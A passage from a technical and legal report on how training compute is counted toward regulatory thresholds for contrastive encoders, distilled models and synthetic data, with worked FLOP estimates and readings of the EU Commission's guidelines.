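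The Commission's exclusion for training auxiliary models would cover JEST's reference model. The exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, that wording could exempt a model's own training whenever the model scores its own data. The Commission can't have intended this, because the general rule counts all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

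California's and New York's laws don't mention data selection either, but their phrase "computing for the original training run" fits scoring data during the run better than filtering it months earlier.

Whether these passes count can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. If the 100-billion-parameter model above uses a scorer a tenth of its size and keeps one candidate in five, each trained token takes 7P FLOP instead of 6P, and the total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who enters only the trained tokens into 6PD would report the lower figure.

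## Contrastive representation learning

JEST speeds up the training of models that match images with captions. These models learn through contrastive learning, which produces encoders, neural networks that turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a vector of several hundred numbers. Training moves the vectors of matching inputs closer together and those of mismatched inputs further apart. A program can then find the picture that best fits a description by comparing vectors. Developers also build trained encoders into larger models, often to let a language model take in images.

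### The loss and a small example

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known contrastive model. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each training step uses a batch of B images with their captions, and the encoders turn each image and each caption into a vector of length d. Comparing every image with every caption gives a B × B table of similarities between −1 and 1, of which only B are between an image and its own caption.

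The usual loss is called InfoNCE. For picture i, it is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_ij ÷ τ) ].

Here s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, so s_ii is the similarity between picture i and its own caption. The sum runs over all B captions in the batch. The expression in brackets is the probability the model gives to the right caption. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. CLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures, and averages the two.

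Take a batch of three pairs with these similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

| | "A dog on a beach" | "A cat on a sofa" | "A red car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the dog | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Picture of the cat | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Picture of the car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For the dog picture, the probability of the right caption is e^8 ÷ (e^8 + e^5 + e^1), or about 0.95, so the loss is 0.05. The cat picture has a loss of 0.32 because the dog caption fits it almost as well as the cat caption does. The car picture has a loss of 0.001. The loss averages 0.123 over the pictures and 0.087 over the captions, and the mean of the two, 0.105, is the loss for the batch. An untrained model with nine equal similarities would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10. The backward pass adjusts both encoders, mostly to separate the cat picture from the dog caption.

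### What a training step costs

Most of the compute goes into the encoders. Each takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is an image patch or a word piece. Comparing the vectors takes about 2 × B² × d FLOP in the forward pass, since each of the B² similarities requires d multiplications and d additions. Adding the backward pass roughly triples this, as it does for the encoders.

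CLIP's largest Vision Transformer, ViT-L/14, used batches of 32,768 pairs and vectors of 768 numbers. Comparing one batch therefore took

2 × 32,768² × 768 ≈ 1.65 × 10^12 FLOP,

or about 50 million per pair. According to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), running one picture through an image encoder of this type takes 81.1 billion multiply-and-add steps, which is 1.62 × 10^11 FLOP. The comparison adds 0.03% to that. A batch would need about 100 million pairs before comparing the vectors took as much compute as producing the image vectors.

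CLIP was trained on its 400 million pairs 32 times, which took about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP for the image encoder, roughly 5 × 10^20 for the text encoder and 2 × 10^18 for the comparisons. Radford and colleagues report 12 days of training on 256 Nvidia V100 chips. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips could have performed 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, so the two estimates agree if utilisation was about 20%. The chips did somewhat more work than the formula gives because the developers recomputed activations, but the European Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of the count.

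Memory limits the comparison more than arithmetic does. A full table of similarities for 32,768 pairs takes 4 GB, so developers have each chip compute only the rows for its own part of the batch. If all 256 chips had computed the full table, the comparisons would have taken about 8% as much compute as the image encoder.

Larger batches give each image more wrong captions to compare with, but the benefit levels off. In control experiments in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, raising the batch size from tens of thousands of image-caption pairs to as many as 86,000 changed ImageNet accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

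### Variants that change the count

Contrastive learning also works without captions. The developer crops or recolours a picture in two ways and treats the two versions, called views, as a matching pair. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (Desai, Ghose and Chakraborty, 2025) describes several such methods. SimCLR runs both views through the encoder and needs large batches to get enough mismatched pairs. MoCo runs the second view through a momentum encoder, a copy whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's. The copy does only forward passes, and updating the average takes a few operations per parameter per step.

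MoCo also stores vectors from earlier batches in a queue and uses them as mismatched examples. The encoder doesn't process those pictures again, so the queue adds only comparisons. Comparing one picture with 65,536 stored vectors of 768 numbers takes 10^8 FLOP, less than 0.1% of a forward pass through an encoder as large as CLIP's.

| Method | Passes per picture | FLOP per parameter per patch |
|---|---|---|
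| CLIP | One training pass | 6 |
| SimCLR | Two training passes | 12 |
| MoCo | One training pass, one forward pass through the copy | 8 |
| SigLIP 2, last fifth of training | Ten training passes, eight of them on small views, and one forward pass through the copy | About 21 |

The last row is an estimate for the Google DeepMind model described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). For most of the run, the model learns from pictures and captions. In the last fifth, the image encoder also learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The copy receives a full view of the picture, while the encoder receives eight partial views and one full view with half the patches masked. If each partial view is 96 pixels wide, it has 36 patches, compared with 256 for the full picture. On that assumption, the extra passes raise the image encoder's compute over the whole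 run by about half. A developer who multiplied the number of pictures by 256 patches would miss about a third of the encoder's total.

SigLIP (2023) replaced InfoNCE with a sigmoid loss, which SigLIP 2 keeps. With this loss, the model classifies each combination of picture and caption separately as matching or not. The example above would have nine combinations, three of which match. The sigmoid loss needs the same B² similarities as InfoNCE, so the number of operations hardly changes.

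Shortening the inputs reduces training compute much more. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) describes training a large image encoder on pictures 84 pixels wide, with captions cut to 8 tokens. The model reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as an open copy of CLIP, with roughly one twenty-fifth of the compute.

### Images with text

Radford and colleagues chose the contrastive loss because it used less compute. They first trained a model to write each picture's caption word by word. A simpler model that predicted only which words appeared, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as efficiently. Replacing that prediction with the contrastive task improved efficiency another fourfold. Two developers with equal training compute could therefore produce very different models just by using different losses.

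More recent work has weakened the case for contrastive training. *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports that training image encoders only to produce captions is often the better choice. This doesn't directly contradict CLIP's results, because CLIP's developers measured how well a model classifies pictures by itself, while OpenVision 2 supplies encoders for larger multimodal models. Developers also combine the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares CLIP with MaMMUT, which gives a contrastive loss and a captioning loss equal weight. A rule that treated contrastive learning as a separate activity would require dividing up the compute of a single training step.

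Some of the compute may not improve the model. CLIP's developers found that performance depended little on the size of the text encoder. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) covers 30 combinations of image and text encoders and finds that a larger text encoder can make the model worse at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The extra operations still count because they update parameters.

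Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, estimate the compute for a version of SigLIP 2 with about 400 million parameters in each encoder. With 256 image patches and 64 text tokens per pair, and 40 billion pairs, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^8) × (256 + 64) × (4 × 10^10) ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

They call this a lower bound because it leaves out the captioning part of the training and later stages at other resolutions. It is still more than four times the estimate for CLIP.

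### Images alone, sound and text

Developers of image-only encoders have increasingly stopped using mismatched pairs. DINO, for example, trains an encoder only to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) puts the training data for DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, at 1.75 trillion and 3.9 trillion image tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter encoder on 3.9 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, before counting the copy's forward passes. An image encoder trained without captions can therefore exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

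In speech, the matching items can come from the same recording. To train wav2vec 2.0, an encoder published in 2020, Facebook's researchers masked stretches of audio. For each masked moment, the model had to pick the right vector from among a hundred wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the recording. At 50 vectors per second, one pass over 60,000 hours of speech with a 300-million-parameter encoder takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so even 30 passes stay below 10^21. Other audio models learn from pairs. CLAP, for example, matches sounds with descriptions. For video, a clip's own soundtrack can serve as the matching item.

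Text embedding models, which search engines use to find relevant passages, learn from pairs such as a question and a passage that answers it. The other passages in the batch serve as mismatches. Developers often start from a pre-trained language model, so the contrastive stage can be short. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on 100 million pairs of 500 tokens each takes 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Pre-training the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes 40 times as much.

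### Choosing the pairs

The choice of pairs affects what an encoder learns. Two crops of one photo can't show both the front and the back of a dog, so an encoder trained only on crops may not learn that the two views belong together. Desai and colleagues describe ways to get more varied pairs, such as matching a picture with its nearest neighbours among the existing vectors, with another picture that has the same label, or, for satellite images, with an image of the same place at a different time.

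Developers also have to choose mismatched pairs carefully. An encoder learns little from telling a dog from an aircraft, so developers look for hard negatives, which are pictures that resemble the original but don't match it. Some of these are false negatives. If a batch contains two cats, the loss pushes their vectors apart even though the pictures show the same kind of animal. Developers can remove similar pictures to avoid this, but removing too many leaves only easy comparisons, and removing too few adds noise. The survey compares these techniques without benchmark scores, so it doesn't establish which gives the largest improvement.

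An experiment with CLIP illustrates the size of the effect. Radford and colleagues used the same compute to train the same network on two datasets of equal size, one from the photo site Flickr and one from their own web collection. Average accuracy across their tests was almost the same, at 29.6% for the Flickr version and 30.0% for the web version. But the Flickr version scored 48.6% on flower species, compared with 21.7% for the web version, and 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%.

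Selection methods also differ greatly in how much compute they use. Mixing stored vectors to make new hard negatives takes very little, but generating new pictures with an image model can take a lot. Tschannen and colleagues used a scoring method related to JEST to improve their two smallest models. One of these had an 86-million-parameter image encoder. At each step of its training, the 400-million-parameter version helped score 64,000 candidate pairs, and the small model trained on the best 32,000. Unless the developers stored the larger model's outputs, running it to score the pairs took about three times as much compute as training the small model on the chosen ones. The small model scored 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% for its predecessor, but its training recipe had changed in other ways too.

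### Which operations count

Contrastive training steps, including the comparisons, count toward the encoder's own total under every law and proposal covered so far.

It is less clear whether the slowly updated copy's forward passes count, since they don't change any parameters by themselves. Under Erben and colleagues' second question, they count because the copy depends on the encoder's current state. The European Commission's general rule for cumulative compute also suggests that they count. If the developer releases the averaged copy instead of the main encoder, no backward pass has run through the released model, but the compute used to train the weights that went into the average still counts under the Commission's rule for averaged weights.

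SigLIP 2 also trains a text decoder to generate captions, but its developers don't release the decoder. Counting the whole training step still seems the better reading, because the learning signal reaches the image encoder through the decoder in the same backward pass, though a provider could call the decoder an auxiliary model and leave out its training. The same reading applies to CLIP's text encoder if a developer keeps only the image encoder.

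### Whether an encoder is a general-purpose model

It is harder to determine whose total includes this compute. The Commission's criterion for general-purpose models requires a model to generate language, images or video. An encoder produces only vectors, so it fails that criterion regardless of how much compute its training took. The Commission treats a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP the same way.

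A model that fails the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and CLIP arguably is. Its developers tested it on more than 30 datasets, with tasks that included reading text in pictures, recognising actions and guessing where a photo was taken. On ImageNet, it reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures. But almost all of these tests involve choosing from a list of descriptions, and CLIP was poor at counting objects. It recognised 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple statistical model that works directly on the pixels.

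Another argument comes from Recital 98 of the AI Act, which attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters trained "using self-supervision at scale". The largest SigLIP 2 image encoder has a billion parameters. Its training took about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP by Ge and colleagues' method, and the extra views and the caption decoder could bring this to around 10^23. Whether learning from captions counts as self-supervision depends on terminology. Radford and colleagues note that researchers had variously described such methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

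On the most natural reading, an encoder released by itself is not a general-purpose model. The Commission singles out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and an encoder that only outputs vectors can't use language for these purposes. This is an interpretation, since none of the Commission's examples is an encoder. One odd consequence is that a language model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP stops meeting the criterion if a developer turns it into a text embedding model, because it can no longer generate text, even though the conversion adds compute.

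An encoder's compute therefore tends to matter legally only once a developer builds the encoder into a larger model, because the Commission's rule on reused weights then adds that compute to the larger model's cumulative total. The 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP for SigLIP 2 would be only 0.3% of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

For small models, the encoder can account for most of the compute. Ge and colleagues trained a 323-million-parameter language model on top of a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, using less than a hundredth of the compute used to train the encoder. Giving the model an image of a document raised its accuracy on digits in answers about the document from 62% to 90%. Similar models without the encoder gained only two or three percentage points. A new encoder with the same design but random starting parameters didn't help, at least over the first 8 billion tokens, so the benefit came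 from the original encoder's earlier training.

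## Distillation from a teacher model

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, so it can benefit from the teacher's training even if it starts from random parameters, unlike a language model built on a frozen image encoder, which contains the encoder's parameters. Training the teacher and generating its outputs can take hundreds of times as much compute as the student's own training run, so the student's total depends heavily on which part of that compute a regulator counts.

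### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the classic form of distillation, the student and teacher models process the same text. At each position, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens would have been plausible, which the single next token in the text doesn't show.

A language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the usual loss for one position as

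L = −τ² Σ_a p_a log q_a, with p_a = exp(t_a ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_b exp(t_b ÷ τ).

Here t_a is the teacher's score for token a and p_a is the resulting probability. The student's probability, q_a, is computed the same way from its own scores. A temperature τ above 1 evens out both sets of probabilities, so the student learns more from unlikely tokens. It also makes the updates smaller, which the factor τ² roughly corrects.

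Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Next token | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's probability, τ = 1 | Student's probability, τ = 1 | Teacher's probability, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" | 4 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.468 | 0.665 |
| "sofa" | 2 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.468 | 0.245 |
| "moon" | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.090 |

At τ = 1, the loss is 0.79, and it would fall to 0.44 if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the next word in the text is "mat", ordinary training pushes the student's probability for "sofa" towards zero, while distillation pushes it towards 0.117, so the student also learns that "sofa" is a more likely next word than "moon". Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at τ = 1, and adding the ordinary loss to the distillation loss made no clear difference.

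A developer can run the teacher during the student's training or run it earlier and store its output probabilities. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the stored outputs for a trillion tokens of text would fill 256 petabytes. Developers can reduce this by keeping only the most likely tokens at each position, as in *Let the Data Decide* (2026). Keeping 32 per position, at six bytes each, takes about 190 terabytes. The teacher's forward passes take the same compute whether they run before or during the student's training.

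### Written answers and the student's own attempts

The student can also train on text the teacher generates, such as worked solutions to maths problems. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can use a closed model through an online service. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter, the same as processing an input token.

In both forms, the student learns only from text it didn't write, so when it later makes a mistake halfway through a solution, it has to continue from text unlike the text it trained on. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains how on-policy distillation addresses this. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and the student learns from comparing the teacher's probabilities with its own.

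The most common version of on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), compares only the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the token the student generated. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the token's reward is log(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or −1.39, and the update makes the token less likely. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per student parameter, in addition to the 6 for training.

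A developer can also mix the two approaches. In *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026), a setting controls how closely the text follows the student or the teacher, from 0 (student alone) to 1 (teacher alone).

A model can be its own teacher. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a method that runs a model on a problem with and without the reference solution, then trains it to make the same predictions without the solution as with it.

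Finally, two models can train together, each learning from the data and from the other's current probabilities. Both run full training steps, which use 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Exchanging the probabilities adds almost no compute, because the training steps already produce them.

### The three costs

Busbridge and colleagues split the compute for distillation into three parts. In the simplified form used for language models, with subscripts T for teacher and S for student, the total is

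C ≈ 6 P_S D_S + 2 P_T D_S + 6 P_T D_T.

The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's forward passes over the student's data, and the third is the teacher's training on its own data.

For example, a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, might supply probabilities for 1 trillion tokens to a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the teacher would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, running it on those tokens 8 × 10^23, and training the student 4.8 × 10^22.

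| What the total includes | Total (FLOP) | Position relative to the EU thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10^22 | Below both |
| Student's training and teacher's forward passes | 8.5 × 10^23 | Above 10^23, below 10^25 |
| All three | 3.7 × 10^25 | Above both |

Running the teacher takes P_T ÷ 3P_S times as much compute as training the student, or almost 17 times as much here. The ratio is often much smaller. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, and the student has 4 billion. In the second stage, the student generates four answers to each of 50,000 prompts. The teacher's passes over those answers use about 16% of that stage's compute.

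Running times are a poor guide to these shares. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that each step took 20% longer when three frozen models, with 16 billion parameters in total, replaced one 4-billion-parameter teacher. If the student has 8 billion parameters, the number of operations per step rose by about 33%. Most of the time goes into writing the answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than reading them. A provider who applied one utilisation figure to the whole run would therefore overstate the compute used for writing.

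### Scaling laws for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. From these runs, they derived a formula for the student's loss L_S on ordinary text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ d₁L̃_S)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ P_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other unexplained symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

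A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its probabilities are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore be equally useful, even if one took far more compute to train.

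Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a limit on student compute that grew with the student's size. When they included the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary training always gave a better student. A company that wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train the small model directly.

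They also calculated the best way to divide a compute budget among training the teacher, running its forward passes and training the student. For students with at least 10 billion parameters and budgets above 10^25 FLOP, the best split was about one-third each. On a project of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the student's training would use 8 × 10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Adding the teacher's forward passes would bring the total to 1.6 × 10^25, which is above it. These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Even their largest model trained on their largest amount of data, 512 billion tokens, would have used less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

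### Distilled reasoning models

Distillation seems to improve a student's ability to solve hard problems more than it improves the loss on web text, which is a poor measure of that ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The students included versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

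*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the student's base model, and the resulting model scored 47%, according to *DAPO* (2025). DAPO, a different reinforcement learning method, later raised this to 50% with half as many training steps, still far below the distilled student's score.

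Fine-tuning the student took very little compute. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per sample, one pass through the data takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the EU's lower threshold. Nearly all of the student's own total therefore comes from pre-training its base model.

Alibaba's Qwen team used both kinds of distillation for its smaller models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how six of them learned first from answers written by larger Qwen3 models, and then from the probabilities those larger models assigned to the smaller models' own answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the results of the second stage. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. The comparison favours distillation somewhat, because the hours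 don't include training the teacher. But a company that already has the teacher does use less compute by distilling, and ranking the two students by compute would put the lower-scoring one first.

A larger teacher isn't always better here either. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained the teachers on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled them into students that hadn't had that training. The 14-billion-parameter student's score on held-out problems rose with the size of the teacher, from 77.7% to 87.3%. The smallest student scored highest with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, at 40.8%, and fell to 37.7% with the largest one.

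Every student larger than its teacher outscored the teacher. When the two were the same size, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of the score from direct reinforcement learning. Bao and colleagues ran each pair only once and compared the student's best checkpoint with the final result of reinforcement learning, so the gap may be slightly larger than it looks.

### Images, video and speech

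Some distillation makes a model faster without making it smaller. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it over perhaps 64 steps, each of which is a full forward pass. In progressive distillation, the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so four rounds reduce 64 steps to four.

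If both models have P parameters, each round takes 10P FLOP per image patch, made up of 4P for the teacher's two steps and 6P for training the student. With 2 billion parameters, 1,000 patches per image and 100 million images per round, four rounds take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The same method works for video, where each clip has many more patches and attention is a larger share of the compute.

The student in progressive distillation normally starts as a copy of the teacher, so its compute total includes the teacher's training under the European Commission's rule on reused weights, even though the rule on distillation would leave it out. The distillation rounds also count because they update parameters. A provider who relied on recital 111 alone could object that these rounds are meant to make the model faster, not more capable.

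Another method trains the student together with a second network, as in a generative adversarial network.

In speech recognition, a large teacher model can transcribe untranscribed recordings, and a smaller student model can train on the results. For 20,000 hours of audio at 50 tokens per second, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher uses about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a student half its size for one pass takes about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Both amounts are far below any threshold, and a model that can only transcribe isn't a general-purpose model.

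Models that take in both images and text can use the same distillation methods as text models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages for the smaller models in that family, which train first on the teachers' answers and then on their own. The teacher and the student both have to process image tokens as well as text, so a count based on text alone would be too low.

### Does the teacher's training count?

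Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count toward the student's total. Paragraph 122 excludes the training of parent models from the cumulative amount, so the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the worked example doesn't count toward the systemic-risk threshold. For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates "in the model", so the teacher's training is excluded because it didn't update the student's parameters.

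The law firm DLA Piper instead tells companies, in its summary of the guidelines, that distilled or quantised versions of models above 10^23 FLOP must take into account the compute used to create the original. This is right for quantised models, which store the original parameters with fewer bits and so contain the result of the original training. But it contradicts the annex for a student model trained from random parameters.

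The confusion may come from paragraph 23, where the Commission says that techniques such as distillation make it hard to separate one model from another. It therefore interprets "model" broadly and treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. One could argue that a provider's distilled version of its own model is therefore still the original model, with the original compute total.

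That argument is weak for the student in the worked example. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and a student trained on a trillion tokens has had its own. Also, if every student were legally the same model as its teacher, the exclusion for parent models would have almost no effect within a company. The argument is stronger when a company only briefly trains a student that already contains most of the original model's parameters, but then the rule on reused weights gives the same result.

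DLA Piper's practical conclusion that a small version of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose could still be correct for some students, because the Commission can treat an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose. A well-distilled student could plausibly be that versatile.

The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it covers self-distillation. This wording probably means that a provider doesn't have to count a model's training twice because the model was also the teacher. As with the matching words about auxiliary models, it can't mean that a model's own training is left out of its total.

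### Do the teacher's forward passes count?

The Commission excludes the compute used to train parent models and doesn't mention the compute used to run them. If the teacher generates private training data, its forward passes count towards the cumulative amount, as they do for any private synthetic data. If it supplies probabilities, its forward passes should also count under the general rule, because developers use the probabilities to improve the student and the exclusion doesn't cover the compute that produces them. This is an interpretation, but the opposite reading would treat two uses of the same forward pass differently, since a teacher computes the probabilities of all possible tokens before it generates one.

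It is less clear whether the teacher's computation counts towards the lower threshold. The teacher's probabilities enter the loss directly, so computing them arguably contributes "directly" to the student's updates. But if the teacher produced them a month earlier, they are stored data like any other, and generating data probably doesn't count towards this threshold. Excluding this computation seems the better reading, because the Commission wanted a criterion that small providers can check easily. In the worked example, including it would raise the student's total from 4.8 × 10^22 to 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only the higher figure meets the compute part of the criterion for general-purpose models.

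Erben and colleagues would count a frozen teacher's forward passes but not its training. However, their second question, about dependence on the model's current state, seems to exclude teacher probabilities for a fixed text. Under that question, the teacher's passes clearly count in on-policy distillation, because the teacher reads text that the student has just written. The answer is less clear for the mixed approach in *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, where the developer can adjust how much the text depends on the student. A yes-or-no rule would have to treat a setting of 0.99 differently from 1, although the compute is nearly the same.

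The table compares how the two schemes treat the teacher's compute. Entries with "probably" are interpretations, and the last column refers to the systemic-risk threshold.

| Form of distillation | Teacher's FLOP per parameter per token | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for a fixed text | 2 | Counted by their examples, left out by their second question | Probably counted |
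| Written answers | 2 | Left out as reusable data | Counted unless the answers are public |
| Probabilities for the student's answers | 2 | Counted | Probably counted |
| Both models train together | 6 | Counted | Training probably left out |

Under Erben and colleagues' scheme, a developer could exploit the difference between the first two rows by saving the teacher's text, discarding the probabilities and leaving all of the teacher's compute out of the total. Counting the teacher's forward passes in every case would remove this incentive. A developer who runs the teacher itself could count them because it knows how many tokens the teacher processed.

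### The case for counting the teacher's training

The main reason to count the teacher's training compute is that the student's abilities depend on it. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student gained far more from training on R1's answers than the same base model gained from reinforcement learning, yet the student's compute total leaves out the compute used to train R1. A regulator who sees only that total would underestimate the student's abilities. Casper and colleagues want to close this loophole.

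But adding the teacher's full training compute would overestimate most students by much more. In the worked example, an 8-billion-parameter model would have a higher total than its 400-billion-parameter teacher. The capacity gap makes the error worse, since a teacher with more training can produce a weaker student. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, the smallest student would have had its highest total with the 14-billion-parameter teacher, but it scored lower with that teacher than with either of the other two largest teachers.

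Another problem is that the teacher's training compute is counted repeatedly. Ten students of one teacher would each add 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to their totals, although the teacher was trained only once. Dividing the compute among the students avoids this, but then whether a student exceeds the systemic-risk threshold can depend on how many students there are. With three students, each gets 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is above the threshold. With five, each gets 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student in the worked example stays below the threshold even with the teacher's forward passes included. The developer may not know how many students there will be when it releases the first.

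The scaling laws also suggest that few companies would train a large teacher only to keep a student's compute total low, because they would get a better student by using the same compute to train it directly. This argument is weaker for companies that already have a teacher, because they can reuse it without training it again.

The exclusion is hardest to defend when teacher and student come from the same pre-trained model. Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and plans 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, which would bring the total above 10^25. The developer could instead apply the reinforcement learning to a copy of the model and then distil the copy into the original. If distillation takes a tenth as much compute as the reinforcement learning, the released model's total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the reinforcement learning counts as training a parent model. Based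 on the results of Bao and colleagues, the released model would be almost as good as the copy, at least for small models and mathematics.

The Commission could answer that the copy is only a stage in the development of the same model, and paragraph 23 would support that reading. The provider could reply that the exclusion has no exception for this case. An explicit exception would settle the dispute by stating that, if teacher and student share a pre-training run, any later training of the teacher counts towards the student's total. The exclusion would still apply to students of an unrelated teacher, and the developer would need only its own training records to apply the exception.

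## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A teacher model's written answers are one kind of synthetic data. Developers also use models to rewrite web pages, make up maths problems and describe pictures. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates its own examples. All these methods use computation to produce the data for later updates, but the 6PD formula covers only the updates.

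### The cost of generated examples

If a generator with P_G parameters writes D_G tokens, and a model with P parameters trains on D tokens selected from them, the compute is about

C ≈ 2 P_G D_G + 6 P D.

Developers usually discard weak samples, so D_G is larger than D. If a developer keeps one in five samples from a 70-billion-parameter generator, each token it keeps takes 7 × 10^11 FLOP to produce. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that token takes 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP, about one-fifteenth as much.

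The first term leaves out the compute for reading the prompt, which also takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This omission hardly matters for a one-line instruction, but it matters more when the prompt contains a whole web page or a picture. The European Commission counts "the forward passes used to generate the data" (paragraph 120 of its guidelines), which most naturally includes the passes over the prompt.

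### Rewritten pages, new problems and new captions

A developer can rewrite web text by giving a model a page and asking it to restate the content, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so a fairly small model can do this. If a 7-billion-parameter model turns a trillion tokens into new text of the same length, it processes two trillion tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting only the output tokens would give half that.

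Rewriting lets a developer reuse good sources without repeating them word for word. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, tested this in its 2025 technical report on the model. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the same text, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritings. The training passes took roughly the same compute in both cases, so 6PD would not reflect the difference in accuracy.

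To create new maths data, the generator writes a problem and several solutions. A program checks the final answers, or the developer keeps the answer that most of the solutions agree on. Erben and colleagues cite results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which models used to need about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. They don't say whether the 2% includes generating the data. They also caution that small models seem to be less flexible than larger ones across different subjects.

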